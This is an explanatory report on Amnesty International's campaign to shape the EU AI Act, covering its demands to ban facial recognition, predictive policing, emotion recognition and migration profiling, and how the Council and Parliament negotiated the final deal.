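# Amnesty International's Advocacy on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act

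## What was the AI Act, and how did Amnesty take part in shaping it?

Between 2021 and 2024, the human rights organisation Amnesty International campaigned for the European Union's AI Act to ban facial recognition in public places, predictive policing, emotion recognition and several uses of artificial intelligence in border control. The Act partly bans some of these practices and exempts much of what police, border and security agencies do. In Amnesty International's *EU: Artificial Intelligence rulebook fails to stop proliferation of abusive technologies* (2024), released on the day the European Parliament adopted the Act, Amnesty's adviser Mher Hakobyan called it a milestone but said it "fails to take basic human rights principles on board".

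### How the Act sorts AI

The AI Act is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024. An EU regulation binds companies and public bodies directly, normally without national legislation. The Act mostly regulates uses of AI, and the duties depend on how much risk lawmakers saw in each use.

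The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk. At the top are the practices banned by Article 5. There are now nine of these. The ninth, which applies from December 2026, was added by the AI Omnibus, an amending law that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and the Parliament approved in June 2026. Next are high-risk systems, which are lawful but subject to duties such as testing, documentation, human oversight and registration. A third group carries only transparency duties, such as making sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Everything else is more or less free of obligations.

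Most of the law's requirements apply to high-risk systems. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explained that, under the 2021 draft, a system could count as high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covered, such as a toy, a lift or a medical device, or if it fell within one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democracy. Before selling such a system, the maker had to manage risks, meet data standards, keep technical documentation, build in human oversight and put the system through a conformity assessment. Makers could largely carry out that assessment themselves, except for some biometric systems for police and immigration authorities.

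Much of this wording came from a 2008 decision on product safety, and the main legal basis was the EU's power to regulate its internal market. These origins help to explain the friction that followed. An engineer can check whether a lift is safe, but better engineering doesn't settle whether a police force should be able to identify everyone at a demonstration.

The provider is the body that develops an AI system or puts it on the market, typically a software company. The deployer is the body that uses it, such as a police force, a border agency or an employer. The 2021 draft confusingly called deployers "users", a term that did not include the people whose faces a camera scans. Nearly all the duties fell on providers. Article 29 of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* required users to follow the instructions, feed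 the system relevant data, monitor it, and suspend it if they had reason to think it posed a risk. Campaigners also wanted deployers to assess the likely harm to people's rights before using a system. The final Act requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to do a version of this, called a fundamental rights impact assessment.

### What the 2021 draft banned

Article 5 of the draft prohibited four practices. Two involved systems that distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm, either by using subliminal techniques or by exploiting a group's vulnerabilities due to age or disability. A third was social scoring by public authorities, meaning ratings of people's trustworthiness that lead to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life. These three bans had no exceptions and covered sale as well as use.

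The fourth, which Amnesty and its allies cared about most, was much weaker. It concerned remote biometric identification (RBI), which means identifying people at a distance, usually without their involvement, by matching faces or other bodily traits against a database. Unlocking a phone with your face doesn't count, because the phone only checks that you are who you claim to be. RBI is "real-time" when it happens as people pass a camera, and retrospective, or "post" in the Act's wording, when it happens later from recorded footage.

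The draft banned remote biometric identification (RBI) only when it was used in real time, in publicly accessible physical spaces, and for law enforcement. Kilian Gross of the Commission explained these conditions to national delegations in September 2021, using three examples (Gross, 2021, *AI Act proposal*). The ban covered police checking every face in a town square against their database live. It did not cover police analysing footage of a past incident to find offenders, as they did after the G20 summit in Hamburg. It also did not cover the Danish football club Brøndby IF, which had scanned faces outside its stadium since 2019 to pick out banned fans. The Commission classed these last two uses as high-risk, so they stayed lawful subject to the usual duties and to data protection law.

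Even inside that narrow band, the draft let police use live RBI for:

- a targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
- finding, identifying or prosecuting the perpetrator or suspect of an offence that the European Arrest Warrant covers and that carries a maximum sentence of at least three years in the country concerned.

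A judge or an independent administrative authority had to approve the use in advance, or afterwards if the case was urgent. Police also had to keep within limits of time and place. Each member state could adopt all, some or none of the exceptions, and had to pass its own law to allow any of them.

Gross described the prohibitions as "deliberately narrow" so that they would be proportionate and not hinder innovation. The Commission singled out live identification on the grounds that it creates a constant feeling of surveillance and immediately affects the person. This is a fair description of live scanning but a less convincing reason for not prohibiting retrospective searches, because someone who attends a protest under cameras cannot know what the police will later do with the footage.

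Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also objected that the draft banned using live RBI but not selling it, so a European company could still export to an oppressive government a system that police at home couldn't use. They also noted that the ban covered only law enforcement, and not other purposes such as crowd control. (This gap is smaller than it looks, because unless a national law authorises the scanning, general data protection law requires consent from each person, which is practically impossible to get in a street.) The draft didn't explain what one "individual use" was either, so a single authorisation might cover everyone on a list of missing children. Their most damaging point was that to use an exception even once, a city has to install cameras and software that can do the same thing every day.

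The draft placed other biometric uses in lower risk levels, with any remote biometric identification (RBI) it did not ban classed as high-risk. Emotion recognition systems, which are said to infer feelings, intentions or deception from faces, voices or other bodily signals, were subject only to transparency duties unless a particular use also fell into a high-risk area. The draft did not ban predictive policing, the use of data to forecast who will commit a crime or where crime will happen. It also largely exempted AI components of the EU's large border and asylum databases if they were in service before a cut-off date.

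Adding bans later would also be difficult. *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), a joint statement by Amnesty and other civil society organisations, pointed out that the draft had a procedure for extending the high-risk list, within its eight areas, but none for extending the list of prohibited practices. Banning a practice that Article 5 left out would require a new law, which is how the ninth prohibition was eventually added. This partly explains why the campaign put so much of its effort into Article 5.

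### Who writes an EU law

The Commission, the EU's executive, is the only institution that can formally propose a law like this one. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament, whose members are directly elected, and the Council of the EU, where the governments of the 27 member states sit. Each first settles its own position, including any amendments. In the Parliament, members called rapporteurs lead work on the proposal, the responsible committees vote on a text, and then the plenary, the full chamber, votes. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiate the final wording in closed meetings called trilogues, a stage that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius call "informal back-room compromise". The Parliament and the Council must then both vote to pass the final text.

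This arrangement is awkward for a campaign about policing and borders. Outside groups have the most access to the Parliament, which votes in public and whose members need voters' support. But the governments that run the police forces and border guards make up the other half of the legislature, and no law passes without them. Negotiators could drop a ban in the trilogues even after a majority in the Parliament had voted for it.

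### Amnesty's part

Amnesty worked on the Act through its European Institutions Office in Brussels. Hakobyan, its advocacy adviser on AI regulation, spoke for Amnesty in press releases throughout 2023 and 2024. But Amnesty did most of the work through coalitions that other organisations ran.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, began coordinating the larger of these in 2020, before there was a draft of the Act, according to Sarah Chander, one of its leaders, in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition*. The founding text was the joint statement of 30 November 2021, which set out nine goals for amending the draft Act. Ten organisations wrote the statement: EDRi, Access Now, Panoptykon Foundation, epicenter.works, AlgorithmWatch, the European Disability Forum, Bits of Freedom, Fair Trials, PICUM (a platform for the rights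 of undocumented migrants) and the consumer body ANEC. Amnesty signed it but was not among its drafters.

Sources differ on how many other organisations signed the statement. This report uses the statement's own count of 114. EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) gives 120, including EDRi. EDRi's list has names that the statement's list lacks, such as DataForGoodBCN and DATAWO, most likely because some organisations signed late. EDRi also noted that the text was a baseline and that some signatories wanted more. Amnesty was one of them. It wanted to outlaw developing and exporting facial recognition for mass surveillance, as well as using it.

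The second coalition grew out of the first. Chander and others had set up a working group on AI and migration. Caterina Rodelli of Access Now recalled in the same interview that they did so partly because some policymakers, and even some people in digital rights, thought migration was not a digital rights issue. On 6 December 2022 the campaigners published a statement on "people on the move", their term for migrants, refugees and asylum seekers. Amnesty signed this statement too. Access Now listed itself, EDRi, PICUM and the Refugee Law Lab first, alongside 163 organisations and 29 individuals. Privacy International's *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move* gives the number of organisations as 192, apparently because it includes the individuals.

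Two months later, the effort was called #ProtectNotSurveil. *A dangerous precedent* (2024), by the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, dates the coalition's start to February 2023 and lists Amnesty as a member. Amnesty was not in the core group that steered the coalition when the European AI & Society Fund interviewed its leaders. The four leaders came from EDRi, Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice, Access Now and PICUM.

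Amnesty also acted in its own name, usually just before a vote. Amnesty International's *Open letter to the Rapporteurs on the EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2023), signed by its secretary general, Agnès Callamard, was sent on 26 April 2023 to the Parliament's two rapporteurs, Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei. It was copied to the committees on the internal market and on civil liberties, which were due to vote on 11 May. The letter was entirely about migration. In a press release about it, Amnesty International's *EU: European Union must protect human rights in upcoming AI Act vote* (2023), Hakobyan added wider demands on surveillance, exports and redress. Amnesty International's *EU: AI Act at risk as European Parliament may legitimize abusive technologies* (2023), a press release issued the day before the plenary vote of 14 June, warned that members might undo what the committees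 had agreed.

Amnesty began by signing the coalition's statements and by the end was helping to write them. Hakobyan is one of eleven named contributors to *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), the coalition's joint analysis of the final text. The analysis states that "we" convinced the EU institutions to require fundamental rights impact assessments, meaning the whole coalition rather than Amnesty alone.

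### Timeline, April 2021 to August 2024

| Date | Event | Amnesty's part |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act | None |
| June 2021 | More than 170 organisations call for a ban on biometric surveillance | Joined the call |
| 30 November 2021 | Joint statement on the draft, with nine goals | Signatory, not a drafter |
| 6 December 2022 | Joint statement on people on the move | Signatory |
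| December 2022 | The Council adopts its position | None |
| 9 February 2023 | Protect Not Surveil launches its website | Coalition member |
| 19 April 2023 | Coalition statement to the Parliament before its votes | Co-publisher |
| 26 April 2023 | Open letter to the rapporteurs | Sole author |
| 11 May 2023 | The Parliament's committees vote | Letter beforehand |
| 14 June 2023 | The plenary votes on the Parliament's position | Press release the day before |
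| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal in trilogue | None in the room |
| 13 March 2024 | The Parliament adopts the final text | Critical statement the same day |
| After the March vote | Protect Not Surveil statement on the final text | Coalition member |
| 3 April 2024 | Joint analysis of the final text | Co-author |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council gives final approval | None |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | None |

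## What did Amnesty want banned, and why?

Amnesty set out its demands mainly in the joint statement of November 2021 and Agnès Callamard's letter of April 2023. Where the two documents overlap, Callamard mostly asked for more.

### Remote biometric identification

The draft banned police from using live remote biometric identification (RBI), with exceptions. Amnesty International and the other signatories of the joint statement wanted the ban to apply to everyone, including private companies, and to cover searches of recorded footage. They also wanted lawmakers to delete every exception and ban the sale of systems that buyers would foreseeably use in prohibited ways. Callamard also wanted the ban to cover EU borders and the spaces in and around detention facilities.

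Amnesty argues that remote biometric identification (RBI) violates the right to privacy and threatens equality and freedom of peaceful assembly. Its own evidence came from New York, Hyderabad and the Occupied Palestinian Territories.

More than 7,000 online volunteers checked every intersection in New York City and found over 25,500 public and private cameras. Amnesty International's *Inside the NYPD's Surveillance Machine* compares the camera locations with census data and police stop-and-frisk records. Areas with more stop-and-frisk incidents were more exposed to cameras that could feed facial recognition. In the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens, the concentration of these cameras rose with the share of non-white residents. Amnesty also estimated that police cameras could have watched people for about 95% to 100% of sample routes to Black Lives Matter protests in 2020. This estimate assumes each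 camera can capture a face from up to about 120 metres away.

These figures show where the police could have used facial recognition, but not where they did. The correlation also doesn't explain why the cameras are there. John Miller, a deputy police commissioner, said that victims of violent crime in the city were "overwhelmingly" non-white and wanted the police to respond, according to The Hill's *Nonwhite areas in New York City subject to greater surveillance*.

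Better evidence of actual use came after the AI Act passed, when a lawsuit produced more than 2,700 police records. Amnesty International's press release about them, *USA* (2025), describes a search for two men at a New Year's Eve celebration. Someone had reported both for not dancing and one for shouting into his phone in "a Middle Eastern language". The records also show that the police stopped tracking the technology's accuracy in 2015, after finding too many errors.

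The Hyderabad study, which Amnesty carried out with the Internet Freedom Foundation and Article 19, also measured camera coverage. Volunteers mapped visible outdoor cameras in two neighbourhoods, and the researchers used police specifications to give each camera a range of at least 30 metres. Amnesty International's *Ban The Scan Hyderabad* puts coverage at 53.7% of the surveyed area in Kala Pathar and 62.7% in Kishan Bagh. (The second figure appears to be an error, since the areas given for Kishan Bagh yield 67.2%.) The city was building a command centre that could reportedly process feeds from 600,000 cameras at once, and police already had facial recognition software to use with them. The state police said the cameras had made the city safer, according to ThePrint's *Amnesty flags CCTV surveillance ‘risk’ in Hyderabad*.

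Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) documents facial recognition in daily use. Researchers interviewed 21 people in Hebron and East Jerusalem, surveyed 10 square kilometres on foot with a 360-degree camera, and verified 39 videos. They also drew on soldiers' testimony collected by Breaking the Silence, an Israeli veterans' organisation. In Hebron, a system called Red Wolf scans faces at checkpoints that Palestinian residents, but not Israeli settlers, must use. It relies on databases that contain only Palestinians, and soldiers use it to decide who may pass. It also records people who never agreed to register. Amnesty did not approach Israeli officials during the research because of the risks to its staff, and a letter it sent before publication got no reply. The Israeli military said it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations", according to The Times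 of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*.

The Hebron findings are the most direct evidence that facial recognition can restrict people's lives, but EU police work under very different conditions from a military occupation. Amnesty thinks all three cases matter to Europe because the technology intensifies whatever discrimination a police force already practises. That's plausible, but the likely harm in the EU would then depend on facts about European policing that none of these studies covered.

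### Predictive policing and risk profiling

The joint statement's signatories wanted to stop police and criminal justice authorities using AI to make "predictions, profiles or risk assessments for the purpose of predicting crimes". This wording covers forecasts about places as well as people. Amnesty objects that such systems undermine privacy, non-discrimination and the presumption of innocence.

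Amnesty had studied one police system directly, a pilot in the Dutch town of Roermond where cameras recorded the licence plate, brand, model and year of passing cars (Vice, 2020). It called on the police to halt all such projects until there were legal safeguards. But the example it used most in its AI Act campaign was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved a welfare system run by the tax authorities.

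Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how the system worked from official documents, above all an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority. From 2013, a parent could go from a risk score to a fraud finding as follows:

1. A self-learning model compared each application with past ones that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. It added up points for several dozen risk factors, one of which was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Non-citizens scored higher.
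2. The tax authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically. They suspended payments to the highest scorers and sent those files to a civil servant, who got no explanation of the score.
3. The civil servant asked the parents for more evidence. Parents who asked what was missing often got no answer.
4. The civil servant could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. A missing signature was enough for the authorities to reclaim all past benefits and stop future ones.
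5. A parent with this label who had received more than €10,000 in a year, or had to repay more than €3,000, was presumed to have acted with intent or gross negligence. Nobody checked. The presumption barred the parent from repaying in instalments.

The authorities also had to recover enough money to pay for their fraud detection, so they had an incentive to accuse people. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and by June of that year 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims.

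The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. This is a poor defence, since a score that goes up because someone isn't Dutch depends on nationality, even if it treats Ghanaians and Germans alike.

Still, the model only selected people for scrutiny. Officials and harsh rules determined what happened to them next, and Amnesty International itself called the model a "small but important" part of the scandal. Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they searched their databases and investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

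The case does support two points about policing. Human review is a weak safeguard when the reviewer sees a high score and no reasons, and a model trained on past enforcement will tend to repeat past judgments. It can't show how accurately police software forecasts crime. The consequences differ too, because the tax authorities could impose penalties themselves, while a criminal conviction needs a court. (Police don't need a conviction to stop or watch someone, though, and that is where a high score could do the most damage.)

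Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) later made a more general argument that covers both welfare and policing. It explains that nobody can observe a person's risk of offending, so developers have to train their models on a substitute, such as re-arrest for reoffending or innocent mistakes for fraud. Arrests depend partly on where police look, so collecting more arrest data doesn't remove the bias. The accompanying press release, Amnesty International's *Global* (2026), calls for a ban on risk profiling in policing, social security and migration, even when a human makes the final decision.

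The argument about substitutes is a good answer to the claim that these systems are neutral. It is a weaker case for a total ban, because officials who choose whom to investigate without software can rely on the same records and prejudices, as the Ghanaian investigation showed.

### Emotion recognition

The joint statement called for a complete ban on emotion recognition. Callamard, in slightly looser wording, called for a ban in migration and "in most other contexts". She argued that these tools threaten privacy, liberty, fair trial and non-discrimination.

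The scientific objection is that faces don't reliably reveal feelings. Amnesty International's letter cites *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues. They concluded that people express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations, and that the same facial movement can accompany different emotions. A scowl might mean anger or concentration, so software could detect the scowl perfectly and still get the feeling wrong.

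As evidence of racial bias, Callamard cited work by the researcher Lauren Rhue, who ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial systems. Both attributed more negative emotions to Black players than to white players.

Her example of border use was iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project in which an animated border guard questioned travellers by webcam while software checked their faces for signs of lying. The letter describes such tools as "deployed at borders", which overstates this case because iBorderCtrl was a research trial.

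The EU's data protection authorities also recommended a ban, with very narrow exceptions, and the UN's special rapporteur on disability rights wanted a moratorium until safeguards were in place. Amnesty's case for a ban is easier to make here than for facial recognition, because a lie detector that doesn't work has no security benefit to weigh against the harm. However, the Barrett review was about faces, while the proposed ban also covered inferences from other bodily and behavioural signals.

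### Migration

Callamard asked the Parliament to prohibit four uses of AI in migration, asylum and border control:

- automated risk assessment and profiling of people on the move as security threats or likely lawbreakers;
- predictive systems used to "interdict, curtail and prevent migration";
- lie detectors and other emotion recognition tools;
- live and retrospective RBI at borders and in and around detention facilities.

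Amnesty International argued that profiling systems discriminate by nationality and ethnicity, and can indirectly reveal sensitive facts, such as a traveller's religion or illness from a meal preference. Callamard also pointed to a visa algorithm that the British government scrapped in 2020 after critics called it racist, and to an American tool set to recommend immigration detention in every case. Such a tool could make a blanket policy look like an individual assessment.

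The joint statement had been more cautious. Its signatories wanted to ban migration profiling only where it restricted the right to seek asylum or made procedures unfair, and wanted lawmakers to class migration forecasting as high-risk. By 2023 Amnesty wanted to ban some forecasting.

Callamard accepted that predictions of migration can help governments prepare to receive and house people. She wanted to ban their use to stop people from reaching EU territory to claim asylum, or in ways that exposed them to refoulement, meaning return to a place where they face persecution or other serious harm.

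This distinction is morally sensible but hard to enforce. A government could respond to a forecast that 5,000 people will reach an island next month by sending tents or patrol boats, and the software would be the same in both cases. A regulator would have to look at how an agency used the forecast, and one agency might send both. Callamard's evidence that the EU already used such tools was also weak, since the source she cited was a feasibility study for such a tool.

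### Exports

In April 2023, Amnesty International called for the EU to ban companies from exporting any AI system it prohibits at home, and to hold high-risk systems for export to the same requirements as those sold in the EU. It argued that EU states shouldn't let companies profit from abuses elsewhere by selling technology too dangerous for Europeans. In June, Amnesty International (2023) added that companies based in France, Sweden and the Netherlands had sold surveillance technology, including facial recognition, to key players in China's mass surveillance system.

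Amnesty's main example was TKH Security, a Dutch company whose cameras Amnesty researchers had found in occupied East Jerusalem. Before the trilogues of October 2023, Amnesty said these cameras were "part of the surveillance apparatus" there. In the underlying research, however, it only suspected that several cameras made by TKH and the Chinese company Hikvision were connected to Mabat 2000, the Israeli police's facial recognition network in the Old City. It could not say with certainty which companies supplied the recognition tools.

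The export ban Amnesty wanted might cover the many camera models it found that could recognise faces without added software. But an ordinary high-resolution camera is not an AI system, so a company could still export one for the buyer to connect to recognition software from elsewhere.

### Would safeguards be enough?

Amnesty's most ambitious claim is that using facial recognition to identify people is incompatible with human rights law, whatever the safeguards. It gives two kinds of reason for this, and better technology would weaken only one of them.

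One reason Amnesty International gives for a ban is that facial recognition systems make mistakes, and make more of them with some groups. It cites the higher risk of false matches for people with darker skin, wrongful arrests in the United States, and a 2018 report that the Delhi police's system was accurate only 2% of the time. Figures like these go out of date, and a law can require testing. Even a good system would still make some errors. If it wrongly matched one face in 10,000, scanning 200,000 people would produce about 20 false alerts, perhaps in a search for a single suspect. But officers can check an alert before acting on it. Error and bias are therefore a strong reason for strict standards but a weaker reason for a permanent ban.

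The other argument is about mass surveillance, and it would apply even if the system made no mistakes. To find one person in a crowd, the software has to scan every passing face and compare it with a watchlist. The police therefore conduct a kind of search on everyone present, without any reason to suspect them. Greater accuracy makes this worse in one respect, because it lets the police track anyone reliably. A court order does not solve the problem, because it limits whom the police look for but the cameras still scan everyone else.

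Defenders of narrow use reply that a state may restrict the rights to privacy and assembly where the law allows it and the restriction is necessary and proportionate, and that the state also has a duty to protect life. Suppose a judge authorises police to scan one railway station for three hours to find an abducted child, and the system immediately deletes every face that doesn't match. The intrusion on each passenger is real but brief, and the benefit could be enormous. The centre-right European People's Party group made a similar argument about terrorism in June 2023, urging lawmakers to "regulate risks and implement strict safeguards".

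The mass surveillance argument alone doesn't answer that example, because it shows that live scanning harms everyone present but not that the harm always outweighs the benefit. To justify a ban without exceptions, Amnesty also has to argue that narrow exceptions won't stay narrow. There is some support for this. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that a city has to install the whole system to use it even once, and the New York records that Amnesty obtained show officers breaking their own department's facial recognition policy. But an internal policy is a weaker restraint than a court order, so the New York records don't show how well judges would keep the exceptions narrow.

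The argument is harder to apply to retrospective searches, because police can take one suspect's face from a recording without identifying the bystanders. Protesters, however, can't be sure that police will limit a search in this way.

*Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification* (Kieslich and Lünich, 2024) reports a survey of 983 German citizens conducted in June and July 2023. Each participant read one of four scenarios in which police used RBI either live or afterwards, and either to catch criminals or to secure a public event. Participants then rated their support for a ban, mandatory independent audits and registration in a public database. Neither the timing nor the purpose significantly affected any of the ratings.

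That fits Amnesty's demand to treat live and retrospective use alike, although Kieslich and Lünich caution that people may not have understood the distinction. People who trusted the police or AI were less likely to support a ban, but trust had no significant overall effect on support for audits or registration. The sample was not representative, and respondents rated each measure separately instead of choosing between them. The results therefore help explain who wants a ban, but they do not show whether the public as a whole would prefer one to safeguards.

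The belief that RBI discriminates was the best predictor of support for a ban, with a standardised effect of 0.41. Its effect on support for audits was 0.12, and on support for registration 0.15. This result is awkward for campaigners because engineers may be able to reduce discrimination in so far as it comes from faulty software. Amnesty would still have its argument against mass surveillance if they succeeded, but the survey had no comparable measure of concern about that.

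## Why did the governments resist, and what did the Parliament give up?

The governments settled their position before the Parliament did, and it gave police and border agencies more freedom than the Commission's draft. Ministers approved it unanimously on 6 December 2022, the day Amnesty and its allies published their statement about people on the move.

### The Council's position

The cover note to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) lists the main changes. Governments explicitly excluded national security, defence and military uses from the Act. They wanted police to have an "appropriate level of flexibility" in using high-risk systems. They also took three uses off the high-risk list: detecting deepfakes for the police, searching large datasets for crime patterns, and checking whether travel documents are genuine.

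The Council kept the ban on live RBI but added more exceptions. According to heise online's *AI Regulation*, police, border and asylum authorities could use the technology on anyone who refused to identify themselves during a check or couldn't prove who they were. Prisons and border control areas would not count as public spaces, so the ban would not apply there.

The Council also strengthened some protections. It extended the ban on social scoring to private companies and required certain public bodies to register in an EU database the high-risk systems they use.

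The governments voted unanimously but disagreed on some points. In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2023), Austria called the partial ban on live RBI "insufficient" and wanted it to cover all purposes, not just policing. It also wanted a general ban on emotion recognition. Unlike Amnesty, Austria would have allowed exceptions for proportionate uses in the public interest. Germany supported the text while asking for unspecified improvements. A month earlier, Amnesty and more than 20 other groups had urged the German government to keep a promise in its coalition agreement to oppose biometric surveillance.

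### The Parliament's position

The Parliament started from nearly the opposite position. Members of its two lead committees tabled their amendments in June 2022, and EDRi's *European Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban* (2022), a post by the Reclaim Your Face campaign, counted 177 members from six of the seven political groups supporting a stronger ban on remote biometric identification (RBI).

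The total of 177 seems to include only 43 members who personally proposed a stronger ban. Of these, 24 proposed banning both live and retrospective RBI completely, but the campaign counted them as representing 158 members because some led on the Act for their groups or tabled amendments on a whole group's behalf. Another 18 wanted a full ban on live use only, and one more wanted to delete the exceptions. Even fewer members opposed a stronger ban. Three wanted to treat RBI as merely high-risk, and 14 wanted a looser ban.

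The two rapporteurs disagreed about recorded footage. Benifei supported the full ban. Tudorache supported a ban on live use only, though a year earlier he had doubted that a prohibition was the right approach. The committees' deal of May 2023 banned live RBI outright but let police search recordings with a court's permission. The Brussels news service Agence Europe described this as a concession to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), which then surprised colleagues by trying to reopen the ban on live use as well.

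At the plenary on 14 June 2023, the EPP proposed exceptions for missing people, terrorist attacks and wanted criminals. All of them failed (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023, *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*). But the amendment on missing children lost by only 268 votes to 300, with 48 abstentions, according to AMBER Alert Europe, a foundation that had lobbied for it. It would have passed if 17 members had switched sides. The Parliament then adopted its whole position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, which made support for the ban look much safer than it was.

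The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), its official summary, shows how much of the campaign's list members had accepted. They voted to ban:

- live RBI in publicly accessible spaces;
- retrospective RBI, except for police prosecuting serious crimes with a judge's authorisation;
- predictive policing based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour;
- emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education;
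- biometric categorisation, which means sorting people by traits such as race or religion using their bodily data;
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV.

The main gap in the Parliament's position was migration. Of the four bans Callamard had requested, the Parliament clearly accepted only the one on lie detectors and other emotion recognition. It did not ban risk profiling of migrants or forecasts used to keep them out, and it classed AI that border authorities use to detect or identify people as high-risk. Tudorache argued that the ban on live RBI covered people on the move, but EDRi doubted in *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) that the Act would address most harmful uses at borders.

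The plenary also rejected amendments against "digital pushbacks", the use of AI to help turn people away unlawfully at borders. A ban on software that monitors crowds for suspicious behaviour failed by 277 votes to 306, according to *Historic vote* (2023), a press release by Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party member who supported the ban.

Amnesty International welcomed the vote as a "landmark decision" but said the Parliament had fallen short on migrants' rights. Hakobyan repeated that no safeguard could make RBI compatible with human rights law. He didn't mention that members had just voted to let police keep using it on recorded footage, although Amnesty wanted that use banned too.

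### The governments' reasons

Negotiations with the Council began the same evening. Governments rarely explained in public why they wanted police exceptions, so the best evidence comes from leaked records of their ambassadors' meetings. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, analysed more than 100 documents from these meetings for the journalism group Investigate Europe. The minutes are known through the passages the journalists chose to quote or summarise, so the governments' full arguments may have been longer and better.

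France cared most about national security. On 18 November 2022, its ambassador told the others that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Eight governments, including Italy, Sweden and Finland, supported France at a later meeting. France defended the exclusion more forcefully than any other government, but it was already in the text that all the ambassadors approved on 18 November.

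The governments officially argued that national security belongs to the member states. Under the wording the Council proposed in December 2023, the Act would be "without prejudice" to their powers in this area, whatever type of body they entrusted with the work. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Maggiore and colleagues that this conflicts with EU court rulings from 2020 and 2022. Under those rulings, private companies that help with national security remain subject to EU law, and governments must justify any exception.

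France also wanted police to be able to search for people by visible signs of religion or political opinion, such as a badge. In a paper of 24 November 2023, it limited this to people involved in violent extremism or posing a terrorist risk. This was narrower than sorting a whole crowd by religion, although the software might have to examine everyone in the crowd to find one badge.

Spain already used predictive policing systems and defended the practice. In October 2023 its ambassador called it "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement", and Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland made similar arguments a month later. Spain also held the Council's rotating presidency, so it was negotiating with the Parliament on behalf of all the governments.

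In a discussion of emotion recognition on 29 November 2023, Denmark's ambassador wanted any ban to be proportionate and limited to cases where the technology might discriminate. Dutch, Portuguese and Slovak representatives were also critical of extending bans to the police. Denmark's condition doesn't answer Amnesty's scientific objection, because it would still allow a lie detector that was equally useless for everyone. The industry association DigitalEurope had a better argument for some exceptions. It pointed to systems that detect drowsy pilots and drivers, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act exemptions, cut-outs and broad mandates top issues*.

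According to the minutes, Greece, where many migrants first reach the EU, "demanded an explicit exclusion" of prisons and border zones from any ban. The published extract gives no reason. This demand too defended what the governments had agreed in 2022.

These documents are good evidence of what governments wanted, but weaker evidence for the journalists' interpretation that a particular government's lobbying produced a particular clause. France and six other governments, for example, wanted to let police use live RBI for more types of crime. The Council's proposal in the final talks listed 19 types, and the final law lists 16.

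The journalists also made claims about what the law now permits, such as that police with national security concerns could freely use AI surveillance on climate protests. The minutes can't establish that. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer quoted in the same article, said an exception in the Act doesn't make a practice lawful, because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights.

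### The December deal

The final trilogue began on 6 December 2023. Eunews' *Non bastano 22 ore* (2023) reported that the first session lasted 22 hours without a deal. An official who was present told Maggiore and colleagues that the negotiators got to the prohibitions at 6am, exhausted after talking through the night. The prohibitions were still unsettled after 32 hours of talks, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*. The two sides agreed shortly before midnight on 8 December, after more than 37 hours of talks by Agence Europe's count.

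Henning's *The Member States' Wish List* published the text that the Council proposed during these talks. The proposed ban on predictive policing was narrow. It would only have stopped police from placing someone under criminal investigation solely because of an AI prediction, with no reasonable suspicion based on verifiable facts and no meaningful human assessment. Police could still have used predictions to decide where to patrol or whom to watch.

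The Parliament's team was divided. Henning, citing the news site Euractiv, wrote that Tudorache seemed to support the Council's demands for at least part of the talks, as did Iratxe García Pérez, who led the Social Democrats in the Parliament and whose party governed Spain. Benifei opposed the demands, and the team eventually agreed on counter-demands with more prohibitions.

Time was also short. The Spanish presidency wanted to finish before the European elections of 2024, in which it expected the far right to gain seats, and before Hungary took over the presidency that summer. If the Parliament had held out for everything it had voted for, it might have ended up with no Act, or had to negotiate a worse one with a less sympathetic majority.

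The table compares the two opening positions with the first accounts of the deal.

| Issue | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Deal, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live RBI by police | Banned, with exceptions | Banned | Banned, with exceptions |
| Retrospective RBI | High-risk | Banned, except for police with a judge's authorisation | Allowed in searches for people convicted or suspected of serious crimes |
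| Predictive policing | Not banned | Banned | Partly banned |
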